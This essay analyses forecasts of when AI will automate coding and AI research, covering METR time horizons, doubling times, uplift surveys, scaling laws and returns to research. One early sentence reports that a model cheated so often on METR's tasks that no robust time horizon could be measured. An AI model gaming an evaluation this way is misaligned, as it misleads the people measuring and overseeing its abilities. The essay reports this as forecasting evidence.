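METR's chart of May 2026 gives Claude Mythos Preview an 80% time horizon of 3.1 hours. Lifland and Jurkovic count a working month as 160 hours and a working year as 2,000, so the distances to one month and to ten years are:

log₂(160 ÷ 3.1) = 5.7 doublings

log₂(20,000 ÷ 3.1) = 12.7 doublings

At four months per doubling, these take 23 and 51 months from May 2026, which gives April 2028 and August 2030.

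A more recent starting point would be better, but there isn't a firm one. In June, METR (2026) could not get a robust time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often. Naam gives a figure of nearly nine hours for METR's benchmark, but it is a prediction from ECI scores. Starting from it would hardly change the dates, because 3.1 hours, doubling every four months, grows to almost exactly that figure in six months.

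The four months per doubling is also an estimate. When Lifland and Jurkovic made theirs in April 2025, METR's horizons had doubled every 7 months since 2019 but every 3.5 months since 2024, and the equivalent figure for SWE-bench Verified was 2.5 months. They chose 4.5 months, with an 80% interval from 2.5 to 9. A year later, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) lowered a more recent estimate of 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland). METR had changed its task suite in January, which made the trend steeper, and new models had stayed on the faster trend.

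| Source of the doubling time | Months per doubling | Months to a one-month horizon | Months to a ten-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's older trend | 7 | 40 | 89 |
| Lifland, April 2026 | 4.5 | 26 | 57 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | 4 | 23 | 51 |
| *METR Time Horizons* (tenfold a year) | 3.6 | 21 | 46 |

Results from a few months can be misleading. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that METR had put GPT-5's 80% horizon at 25 minutes. A reader replied that *AI 2027*'s chart showed four hours by the end of that year, and doubted that any model would get near that in time. But by May 2026, METR's chart showed a model at 3.1 hours. That is 2.9 doublings in nine months, or one about every three months, although METR changed its tasks in between.

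### How long a horizon does the job need?

Forecasters disagree far more about the horizon required than about the doubling time. Jurkovic's median estimate of the required horizon in 2025 was a month and a half. He noted that METR's human baseliners had a horizon of only about 90 minutes, so AI might outperform people at many coding tasks well before it could handle month-long ones.

Lifland started with six months, measured by how long the best engineers would take to do real work. He then raised the figure to ten years on METR's scale, because METR's tasks leave out many of the difficulties of real work and its baseliners are slower than staff who know the code. His 80% interval ran from one month to 1,200 years. That range spans nearly 14 doublings, more than the distance from 3.1 hours to ten years.

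By April 2026, Kokotajlo had lowered his requirement from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Lifland's requirement was 125 years. The last column of the next table assumes that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Required 80% horizon | Doublings from 3.1 hours | Months, at 4 per doubling | Months, if doublings get faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 5.7 | 23 | 18 |
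| Six weeks (Jurkovic, 2025) | 6.3 | 25 | 19 |
| One year (Kokotajlo, 2026) | 9.3 | 37 | 25 |
| Ten years (Lifland, 2025) | 12.7 | 51 | 29 |
| 125 years (Lifland, 2026) | 16.3 | 65 | 33 |

In replies on the AI Futures Project's blog, Lifland calculated how this disagreement changes the dates. With Kokotajlo's settings, the group's model gave June 2028 for an automated coder. Using Lifland's slower doubling time moved that to October 2028, and also requiring 125 years instead of one moved it to December 2029. The longer requirement added seven doublings but only 14 months, because in the model each doubling takes less time than the one before.

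Lifland thinks he and Kokotajlo differ partly because Kokotajlo would accept a lower success rate. They also count hours differently when many people work on a project at once, so the same project can be much longer by one count than by the other. Kokotajlo also argues that AI only has to improve fast enough to keep its horizon longer than the tasks it faces. Lifland says he doesn't fully understand this argument.

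### Do doublings get faster?

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the total time for n doublings is:

total time = T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1

T is the time for the first doubling. As the number of doublings, n, grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total time approaches 10T, which is 40 months if T is four months. On this assumption, AI would reach an infinite horizon by September 2029.

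In 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic gave this pattern a 40 to 45% probability. They cited the faster growth since 2024, and noted that people seem to find it easier to go from one-month to two-month tasks than from one-day to two-day tasks. Someone who can run a project for a month has most of the skills needed to run it for two.

A critic who examined the forecast's code in 2025 found the curve hard to justify. The date when the curve becomes infinite doesn't depend on the starting horizon, so a model with a horizon of a nanosecond would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one with a horizon of an hour. The critic also doubted that long tasks get easier for language models, since there are far more worked examples of short tasks to learn from. To show how little could be concluded from the data, the critic fitted two accelerating curves to METR's results, each with three adjustable numbers.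 Both fitted about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months.

A constant doubling time is therefore the safer assumption, although it may be too long if AI speeds up its own development. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) later listed the shape of the curve as one of the method's huge weaknesses and said it isn't clear whether any finite horizon would be enough for the job.

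The gap is also wider on real work. Starting from Naam's sixteen-minute horizon at OpenAI, reaching a one-month horizon would take 9.2 doublings, or 37 months at four months per doubling. It may take longer, because Naam finds that this horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's chart would predict.

OpenAI's results on longer tasks look better. Agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, which on METR's usual curve amounts to the horizon doubling about every four months. This difference may arise because models are learning to do harder work faster than they are eliminating occasional failures on easy work. Those failures strongly affect the 80% horizon, and they also matter to an employer who wants to leave an AI system unsupervised.

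### Listing the missing abilities

Task length is only one of the things that separate a test from a job. Lifland and Jurkovic preferred a method they called benchmarks and gaps, which deals with the others separately:

1. Forecast when AI will match the best person on RE-Bench, the set of AI research engineering tasks on which they put that level at 1.5.
2. List what a system at that level would still lack, and define a milestone for each gap. Each milestone is harder than the one before, so AI has to pass them in order.
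3. Estimate how many months each gap would take if AI kept improving at its 2024 speed.
4. Convert the total into calendar time, allowing for AI that speeds up research along the way.

They gave their own estimates for each gap and also asked forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, for theirs. These are the medians, in months of progress at the 2024 speed:

| Gap | What AI must become able to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
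|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Finish tasks of about a month, with clear instructions and automatic tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Complex codebases | Do the same in software of over 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Missing feedback | Work from a vague description, without tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Handle several codebases that depend on one another | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialisation | Do the exact projects that AI companies do | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
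| Cost and speed | Run 30 times as many copies as there are engineers, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Unknown gaps | Anything not on the list | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of medians | | 43 | 33 | 75 |

Most of these numbers are judgments informed by some data. For complex codebases, Lifland noted that METR's longer tasks involve proportionally more code. He guessed that the jump to 500,000 lines was like a fourfold increase in code, or two doublings, which would take six months at three months each. He then halved that to three months because no other part of the task was getting harder.

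Lifland's estimate for missing feedback has less support. RE-Bench lets a system check its score as it works and keep the best of several attempts. He guessed that losing this help would set AI back by 1 to 18 months. He multiplied this by 2 to 10, because real work gives even less feedback, and then by 0.1 to 0.5, because AI would have learned much of the skill while crossing the earlier gaps. The geometric midpoints of those ranges multiply to about four months. Lifland asked OpenAI's o3-mini to combine the ranges and accepted its answer of 0.8 to 45 months, which gave a median of six.

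Jurkovic had some measurements of the same gap. METR rates some of its tasks as messier, meaning more like ordinary work. For tasks of under an hour, the best models' performance on messy tasks was about 15 months behind their performance on tidy ones. For longer tasks, it was about seven months behind. He still chose three months, partly because he expected AI to learn much of this skill while crossing the earlier gaps.

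### Why the medians don't simply add up

The sums in the table understate the medians of the totals, because closing each gap has a small chance of taking much longer than expected but can't take less than zero time. Suppose two unrelated gaps both have Lifland's estimate for missing feedback, a median of 6 months and an 80% interval from 0.8 to 45. The medians add up to 12 months, but the median of the total is about 18, because there is a good chance that at least one gap takes well over 6 months.

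The median of the total would equal the sum of the gaps' medians if the gaps were perfectly correlated. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed a correlation of 0.7, so the true medians of their totals are somewhat higher than the sums.

The forecasters then assumed that better algorithms and more computing power each contributed half of AI progress in 2024, and that AI would speed up only the algorithmic half. Lifland's median estimate was an 8.5-fold speed-up by the time a superhuman coder arrives. If the speed-up grows at a constant percentage rate from about 1.2-fold at the start, his 43 months of progress take only about 22 calendar months. This shortens his wait by about 21 months, more than any single gap adds.

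The critic who examined the code also extended the same formula back to 2022, which implied that progress then was about 0.6 times as fast as in 2024. But Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools sped up algorithmic progress by only 3 to 30% over that period.

### What the critics said about the gaps

FutureSearch agreed with the method but disagreed with the numbers. Dan Schwarz, who wrote up its reasons, says the largest disagreement was over missing feedback. Current training relies on human raters or automatic tests. He argues that if a project takes a person six months, developers will struggle to gather training data or check the results in much less time. FutureSearch also thought that changing 20,000 lines in a large codebase is a different kind of work from changing 500, so the trend in lines of code may not continue. It expected the cost of running a model to fall about tenfold a year,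 while Lifland and Jurkovic used roughly 50-fold. Its biggest worry among the unknown gaps was whether teams of agents could communicate and set priorities. Its median date for a superhuman coder was 2033.

Evidence from 2026 mostly supports FutureSearch's view on feedback. Newsroom America explains that the trial-and-reward training behind the gains in coding and mathematics is harder to use when success is vague or slow to confirm. In METR's November tests, models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said he wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

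The critic's most serious complaint was about the first step. To estimate when AI would score 1.5 on RE-Bench, Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-curve to past scores and assumed that scores would level off at around 2.0. When the critic estimated the ceiling from the data instead, the fit suggested that AI was already near it. With any ceiling below 1.5, the curve would never reach 1.5. The simulation also didn't use the fitted curve, because each forecaster entered a range of dates by hand. Lifland replied that they had taken the curve into account when choosing those dates, although Jurkovic's were clearly earlier than the curve's.

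The authors paid the critic $500 for finding mistakes and agreed to correct them and explain the model more clearly. They maintained that a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility, and asked what better model people should use. The critic declined to offer one and advised making plans that would work under a wide range of outcomes. That is good advice, but it doesn't help someone who has to choose between a plan that takes three years and one that takes ten.

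A different objection is that lists of missing abilities are always too short. People are bad at judging what a task requires, so new gaps appear when AI closes the old ones. For instance, researchers once thought that a machine that played chess well would have to be generally intelligent. Lifland accepted the comparison as a warning, but replied that earlier benchmarks fell much more obviously short of what a superhuman coder needs.

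The row for unknown gaps is meant to cover this problem, but it makes up only about 13% of Lifland's total and 9% of Jurkovic's. FutureSearch's 20% is easier to defend. The list is still useful because it shows where people disagree. Most of the difference between 43 and 75 months comes from four rows, and researchers could test some of those directly, for example by giving agents the same project with and without automatic tests.

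### Measuring how much AI speeds up the work

The third procedure starts from the people who do the job now. Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up their work, so an uplift of 2 means that engineers get twice as much done. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so Lifland and colleagues track the excess over 1 and assume that it doubles at regular intervals:

months remaining = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

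Kokotajlo's median estimates in August 2026 were a present uplift of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months. The uplift's excess over 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. On those estimates, the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

The main advantage of this method is that the choice of target matters less. In the group's full model, the required uplift is 32 instead of 20, which adds only 0.7 doublings, or about three and a half months. With time horizons, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's targets differ by seven doublings.

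The weak point is the present level. Here is the same calculation for four estimates of it, with a second column for a faster doubling time:

| Present coding uplift | Doublings to 20 | Months, at 5 per doubling | Months, at 3.5 per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 (low end of METR's study) | 8.9 | 44 | 31 |
| 1.2 (high end of METR's study) | 6.6 | 33 | 23 |
| 2 (Kokotajlo) | 4.2 | 21 | 15 |
| 4 (Anthropic staff survey, April 2026) | 2.7 | 13 | 9 |

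The two lowest figures come from a METR study of developers working with and without AI. METR thinks they are too low, because people who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to take part. The 4 is the average of Anthropic employees' estimates for themselves, and people tend to overrate tools they enjoy using. Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7 for AI research work as a whole, which suggests a higher figure for coding alone.

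The faster doubling time also comes from Anthropic's surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The excess over 1 grew twelvefold, doubling every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to about three and a half months because the later survey followed the release of a model that was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought progress was slower.

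They argue that exaggeration by staff shouldn't distort the growth rate much unless it has been getting worse. This is true if staff exaggerate the excess by a constant factor. But if they overstate their whole speed by a constant 20%, the true figures would be 1.04 and 3.3, and the excess would have grown 56-fold instead of twelvefold. When uplift is close to 1, a small error in it greatly changes the number of doublings.

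Newer surveys give even higher figures. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model in October reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier. If that figure is taken literally as coding uplift, the target is 0.8 doublings, or four months, away. Infobae reports that METR considered the answers very weak evidence because they came from quick, informal polls. One person's productivity gain also doesn't carry over to a whole company.

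### From faster workers to faster progress

When engineers become more productive, AI progress speeds up by much less than their productivity rises, because they still have to wait for experiments to run on a limited number of chips. In 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic guessed that a 50% gain in productivity might speed up algorithmic progress by only 15%.

That is why METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed surprised forecasters more than the staff surveys did. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI. Progress on Anthropic's benchmark index had sped up by a factor of 1.9, and 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone had made overall progress about 1.7 times as fast.

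The blogger Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. Zvi adds that the case for a change in trend depends on unreleased models. With public models alone, the data also fit a single jump at Claude Mythos followed by the old rate of progress.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. But it warned that the index, which contains tasks that are easy to check, may exaggerate real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, though it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and had little confidence in this conclusion.

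### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model puts these estimates into a simulation of how computing power, human researchers and AI labour combine to improve AI. Its central unknown is how much effective compute an automated coder needs. The original version set this amount using time horizons. The August version can also use uplift, by choosing the amount that best fits both the current uplift and its growth rate.

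A third option uses revenue. The leading AI company's annual revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 ECI points, so a forecaster can guess how much a company with an automated coder would earn and work backwards to the ECI score. Revenue is a measured figure in company accounts, but it also depends on prices, marketing and how much computing power a company can spare for customers.

All three options gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date for an automated coder, which made him somewhat more confident. But he chose the inputs for all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The group tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but admits it may still have leaned towards its existing views without noticing. Lifland did look at the simple uplift model's results before setting his inputs.

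Kokotajlo and his co-authors also adjusted the model's output in different ways. Halstead thought the model left out too many possible obstacles, so he lowered the probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from the model's 70% to 60%, and by 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

### How the forecasts moved

The group has moved its forecasts both earlier and later. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for a superhuman coder was early 2028.

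| Date of forecast | Target | Median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 (Jurkovic), 2030 (Lifland), 2033 (FutureSearch) |
| About January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | Slightly earlier than in April |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 (all the authors) |

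Lifland's models changed more than his overall view did. In May 2025, after suggestions from a reader, Peter Johnson, he revised both models from the original forecast. The median moved from August 2027 to February 2029 in the model that extends time horizons, and from December 2028 to March 2030 in the one that adds up gaps. The largest change was to allow for diminishing returns to research. Before the revision, he had set his overall median at 2030, later than either model's, because he expected both to have faults he hadn't found. In August 2026 he thought this had been the right decision.

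The group has also graded the scenario itself. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared each measured quantity with the scenario's prediction and found that progress was about 65% of the predicted pace. They revised this to about 75% in July, with more data, and the August update gave a range of 70 to 90%. For example, the scenario predicted a best score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025, but a reader of tdo's post put the actual best score at about 75% that month.

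According to the August update's calculations, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at a steady 75% pace and in early 2028 at a 60% pace. The grade depends on how the forecasters combine the results. In the February grading, averaging over categories of prediction gave 58 to 66%, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The forecasters graded their own predictions, but to their credit they published results showing that progress was slower than they had predicted.

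Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecasts sharply after METR's report on Anthropic. According to their *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although most of the scenario's other measures are behind schedule. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. A company would rather rely on such an AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, then the most bullish of them, had given such an AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

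A company that could do without its researchers could presumably also do without its programmers, so the new target includes the old one and adds research taste, the judgment to choose which experiments are worth running. The authors extended the recent trend in this skill and got dates from July to September 2027. But designing a good evaluation takes research taste, and models had just failed to design a useful one for METR. The other simple trends the authors extended mostly give dates between late 2027 and mid-2028.

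Their earliest date comes from the AI Futures Model. Before METR's report, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November 2026. The authors kept only the simulated histories in which it had happened, and in those the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. But a model that gave such a low probability to what happened is probably wrong somewhere, and the histories they kept would share any such fault. They call their analysis of the error highly preliminary. They also found that the date moved later when they required the histories to match a smaller speed-up in May 2026 as well. This forecast can be checked within a few months, unlike most forecasts of this kind.

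## When each further gain costs more or is worth less

An estimate that multiplies the number of remaining steps by a constant time per step assumes that each step will be no harder than the last. People who doubt this say that AI has "diminishing returns", by which some mean that each extra unit of ability takes more computing power than the one before. Others mean that each improvement takes more research, because the easy ideas have already been found. The phrase can also mean that extra ability brings less practical benefit once a system is good enough. Any of these can be true without the others, and each changes a different number in the estimate.

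### Compute and prediction loss

The claim about computing power rests mainly on scaling laws, which relate a language model's prediction loss to the resources used to train it. OpenAI published the best-known ones in 2020. For compute, the law is:

loss = constant × compute^(−0.05)

Ten times as much compute cuts the loss by about 11% (10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89). Halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute (2^(1 ÷ 0.05) = 2^20).

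Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that accuracy scales very poorly with compute and data. If accuracy is 1 divided by the loss, the compute needed grows as the 20th power of accuracy, and the data needed as the 11th power. Computer scientists rarely call a problem tractable if the resources it needs grow that fast. OpenAI's chart for its o1 model looks worse still, because each equal gain in accuracy on a mathematics contest requires multiplying the compute. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each clearly improved on the model before, but each took about 70 times as much compute as its predecessor. Better algorithms cut the compute needed about threefold a year, but Ord says this only lowers the starting amount and leaves the curve just as steep.

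Ord finds progress impressive over time but poor per dollar. He doesn't conclude that it is about to stop. Companies could keep going because they had a lot of room to increase spending, and because a system that could replace much of human labour might justify an enormous expense.

The 20th power depends partly on how we measure accuracy. When the loss falls from 6 nats to 3, the probability a model typically gives the right token rises from about 1 in 400 to 1 in 20. By Ord's measure, accuracy has doubled, but we could just as well call this a twentyfold improvement. The exponent also depends on whether we subtract the part of the loss that no model could remove. The 2020 law has no such floor, but the later law behind the Direct Approach does. Under the later law, ten times as much compute cuts the reducible loss by 29%, so halving that loss takes about a hundred times as much. Ord considers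 the later law worse news because total loss levels off at the floor, which is true, but developers can only work on the reducible part.

A forecaster who counts in orders of magnitude has already allowed for this kind of diminishing return, because each step is ten times the size of the last. Adding a penalty for it would count it twice. The scaling laws are more useful as a warning about money, since each step costs ten times as much as the last unless chips get cheaper or algorithms improve.

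### Small gains in accuracy over a long task

Small improvements in accuracy can make a large difference to long tasks. Suppose a system succeeds at each action with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task. Its chance of completing n actions is pⁿ, so the number it can complete with probability s is:

n = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

| Success per action | Actions completed half the time | Actions completed 80% of the time |
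|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.5% doubles the length of task a model can complete, though the gain looks trivial on a benchmark of single questions. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this relationship in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that short tests make progress look slower than it is. Task length can keep doubling even if each gain in accuracy is half the size of the last.

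The formula is an incomplete reply to Ord. At high accuracy, the length of tasks a model can complete is inversely proportional to its failure rate. If failures fell only as fast as prediction loss in the 2020 law, ten times as much compute would make those tasks just 12% longer. With the later law's exponent, they would be 41% longer. By the rule of thumb from METR's data, they get five times longer. Failure rates on real tasks must therefore have fallen much faster than prediction loss. Better algorithms explain some of this, because the rule of thumb includes their gains with those from compute. Training models to reason and check their own work probably explains some of the rest.

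### What happened when models had to keep a running total

Sinha and colleagues tested how long models can carry out a simple plan without a mistake. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On every turn, the model got a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning.

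Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn. But by the fifteenth turn, even the best of them in the first experiment, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, got fewer than half of its runs right. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn wouldn't have fallen below half until turn 69. Larger models lasted much longer than small ones, and the benefit of size didn't seem to shrink, although the researchers tested at most four sizes from any one family and didn't fit a scaling law.

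The models' accuracy on each turn also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns to include a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors the record contained, the more the model made by turn 100. Larger models coped better with a long record, but the errors in it still affected them. The errors did not affect models that reason before they answer.

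In another test, the models had to add up as many numbers as they could in a single turn and get the total right at least 80% of the time. If we assume a constant failure rate, the results imply these rates per number:

| Model | Numbers added | Implied failures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

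On a test of single additions, these models would all score above 99.8%, too close to tell apart. Large models that answered without reasoning first couldn't get past six numbers.

The experiment supports the claim that short tests hide differences in reliability. It is weaker evidence about real work, where a model has to choose its own actions and a short program could do the adding. Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. The models tested are also more than a year old.

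### If errors cluster, or the system can fix them

The formula assumes that every action is equally likely to fail, whatever happened before, and that no mistake can be corrected. Both assumptions are often wrong, and the second has a large effect on the result. A system that fails at 1% of its actions but notices and repairs nine out of ten failures has an effective failure rate of 0.1%. It then has a 50% chance of completing a task of 693 actions, instead of 69. Teaching a system to check its work can therefore help as much as cutting its initial failure rate to a tenth.

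This is why it matters whether one error makes later errors more likely. If it does, a model is less likely to recover in a task where mistakes can be fixed. Later errors can't make the result worse in the running-total test, because the first one already ruins the run.

Clustered failures can also make the formula too pessimistic. Suppose a model fails at 10% of its actions on one task in ten and never fails on the others. Its average failure rate is 1%, so the formula gives it a 37% chance of completing a 100-action task. But it would complete about 90% of such tasks.

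### Does an agent have a half-life?

Researchers can use METR's data to test whether AI agents fail at a constant rate. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord assumes that they do, so an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of the time a person would need for the task. Under this assumption, the agent's 50% time horizon is a half-life, like that of a radioactive atom.

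Ord has since changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a slightly more general curve, the Weibull distribution:

P(success) = 2^(−(t ÷ h)^k)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and k describes how the failure rate changes during the task. The rate is constant if k is 1 and falls if k is below 1. Hamilton found that k was significantly below 1 for every model, and usually about 0.6. For people it was about 0.37. Newer models had longer horizons but about the same k.

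This is what the curves give for a 50% horizon of ten hours:

| Curve | Success on one-hour tasks | Success on 100-hour tasks | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate (k = 1) | 93% | 0.1% | 9 minutes |
| AI models (k = 0.6) | 84% | 6% | 31 seconds |
| People (k = 0.37) | 74% | 20% | under half a second |

The new curve predicts higher success rates than the half-life model on very long tasks and lower ones on short tasks. The last column shouldn't be taken literally, especially for people, whose reasons for failing 1% of half-second tasks would differ from their reasons for failing ten-hour ones. The low value for people may also be partly due to METR's bonus scheme, which encouraged some of them to give up early.

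The average failure rate can fall as tasks go on even if it is constant within every task, so a falling rate doesn't have to mean that agents get better as they go along. If some tasks are nearly hopeless for a model and others are easy, the model fails the hopeless ones early, and the tasks still running are mostly easy.

Hamilton also compared the Weibull curve with the one METR uses. METR's curve fits slightly better, but Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data. The two curves give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of about twenty, or 4.3 doublings. An employer who needs 99% reliability therefore can't use these data to estimate to within a year when AI will reach it, even if each doubling takes only four months.

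### The cost of another nine

Engineers often describe reliability in nines, so 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. A common rule of thumb is that each added nine takes as much work as the last. People usually cite it to counter optimism about early demonstrations. If a demonstration works 90% of the time and the product must work 99.999% of the time, the rule implies that four fifths of the work remains.

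The argument about nines of reliability uses the same arithmetic as the argument that small gains compound, although the two sound like opposites. Each added nine, such as going from 90% to 99%, cuts failures tenfold and lets an AI complete tasks ten times longer, which is 3.3 doublings. If every nine takes the same time, task length grows exponentially, as METR's chart shows. At four months per doubling, a nine takes 13 months. People who make the two arguments disagree about how many nines a job needs.

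Naam estimates that models at OpenAI complete sixteen-minute tasks 80% of the time. If a model takes one important action a minute and can't fix mistakes, this means it fails at 1.4% of its actions. A working month of 160 hours has 9,600 such actions, so completing it 80% of the time requires a failure rate of about 1 in 43,000. That is 600 times lower, which equals 2.8 nines (tenfold reductions) or 9.2 halvings. The time horizon would also have to double 9.2 times to go from sixteen minutes to 160 hours.

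The rule may be too optimistic for high reliability, because rare failures are hard to find. To be 95% sure that a system fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, testers need about 3,000 attempts without a failure. For one in 10,000, they need about 30,000. Even if each fix takes the same effort, each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99.9% to 99.99%, takes ten times as many test attempts. METR's trends cover success rates of 50% and 80%, so they can't show whether progress slows for this reason.

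### Cheaper abilities and dearer frontier models

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected current and past prices for running AI benchmarks. The price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. They attributed about a threefold yearly gain to better algorithms, after limiting the data to open models to remove changes in competition between sellers and adjusting for cheaper hardware. But over the same period, the price of running the best models rose three- to eighteenfold a year, because those models were larger and reasoned for longer.

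Newer evidence is similar. In October 2026, Tadepalli combined that algorithmic estimate with three based on training and got a gain of about 2.5-fold a year, with a plausible range of 1.5- to 7.5-fold. Spending on running models has also kept rising. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

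AI may be able to do a task before it is cheap enough to be worth using. Suppose a specialist charges $150 an hour, or $6,000 for a 40-hour week, and the first AI that can do the same work costs $60,000 in compute. If prices keep falling five- to tenfold a year, the AI will match the specialist's price after 12 to 17 months. This delay comes once, after AI gains the ability, and doesn't slow the steps towards it. The delay could be longer for work that no benchmark measures, since developers have less reason to make a small model good at it.

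### Does research get harder?

Researchers find easy improvements first. Removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and data both brought large gains, and nobody can make those discoveries again. Economists summarise the effect as the return to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles:

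r = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

Both rates are logarithmic. Tadepalli uses 0.92 a year for efficiency and 0.86 for research effort, based on staff numbers at leading AI companies, which gives 1.07. He also lists earlier estimates by other researchers:

| Software | r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, mainly the compute to run them (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
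| Language models, compute to train them | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Computer vision (two estimates) | 1.2 and 1.26 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, guess 1 to 4 for AI software as a whole. They start from similar figures and raise them to account for gains that efficiency measures leave out, such as fine-tuning and new abilities. Each adjustment is up to a factor of two and is mostly based on judgment.

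While people do the research, the time for efficiency to double is ln 2 ÷ (r × growth rate of research effort). With Tadepalli's figures, that is nine months, and it would be eighteen if research effort grew half as fast. The past pace of AI progress has therefore depended on companies more than doubling their research staff every year. If they stopped hiring and AI didn't make up the difference, each doubling would take 2^(1 ÷ r) times as long as the one before.

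If AI did all the research, better software would also mean more research, because the same chips could run more copies. Each doubling would then take 2^(1 ÷ r − 1) times as long as the last:

| r | Human researchers, fixed number | AI researchers, fixed number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 4.7 times as long | 2.3 times as long |
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 1.35 times |
| 1 | 2 times | the same |
| 1.07 | 1.9 times | 0.96 times |
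| 3 | 1.26 times | 0.63 times |

Eth and Davidson imagine that the first doubling under AI takes a month. If r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. If r is 3, those four take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days, and progress keeps speeding up until it nears some physical limit.

The estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, the dividing line, so we can't tell from the data whether automated research would speed up or slow down. Small changes in assumptions can move an estimate across that line. If we keep Tadepalli's efficiency growth but assume that research effort triples each year, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* does to allow for computing power as well as staff, r falls from 1.07 to 0.84. In Tadepalli's model, research speeds up only if r is above 1 and AI takes over new research tasks fast enough.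 Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations, a figure he says is not a probability.

The estimates are probably too high. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that they come from years when compute grew rapidly, so some of the gains credited to research may have needed the extra compute. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes much of the experts' disagreement to flawed data and models. Progress may also be uneven. Gundlach and colleagues describe long periods of small refinements between rare design changes, so an average time per step can be badly wrong over two or three years.

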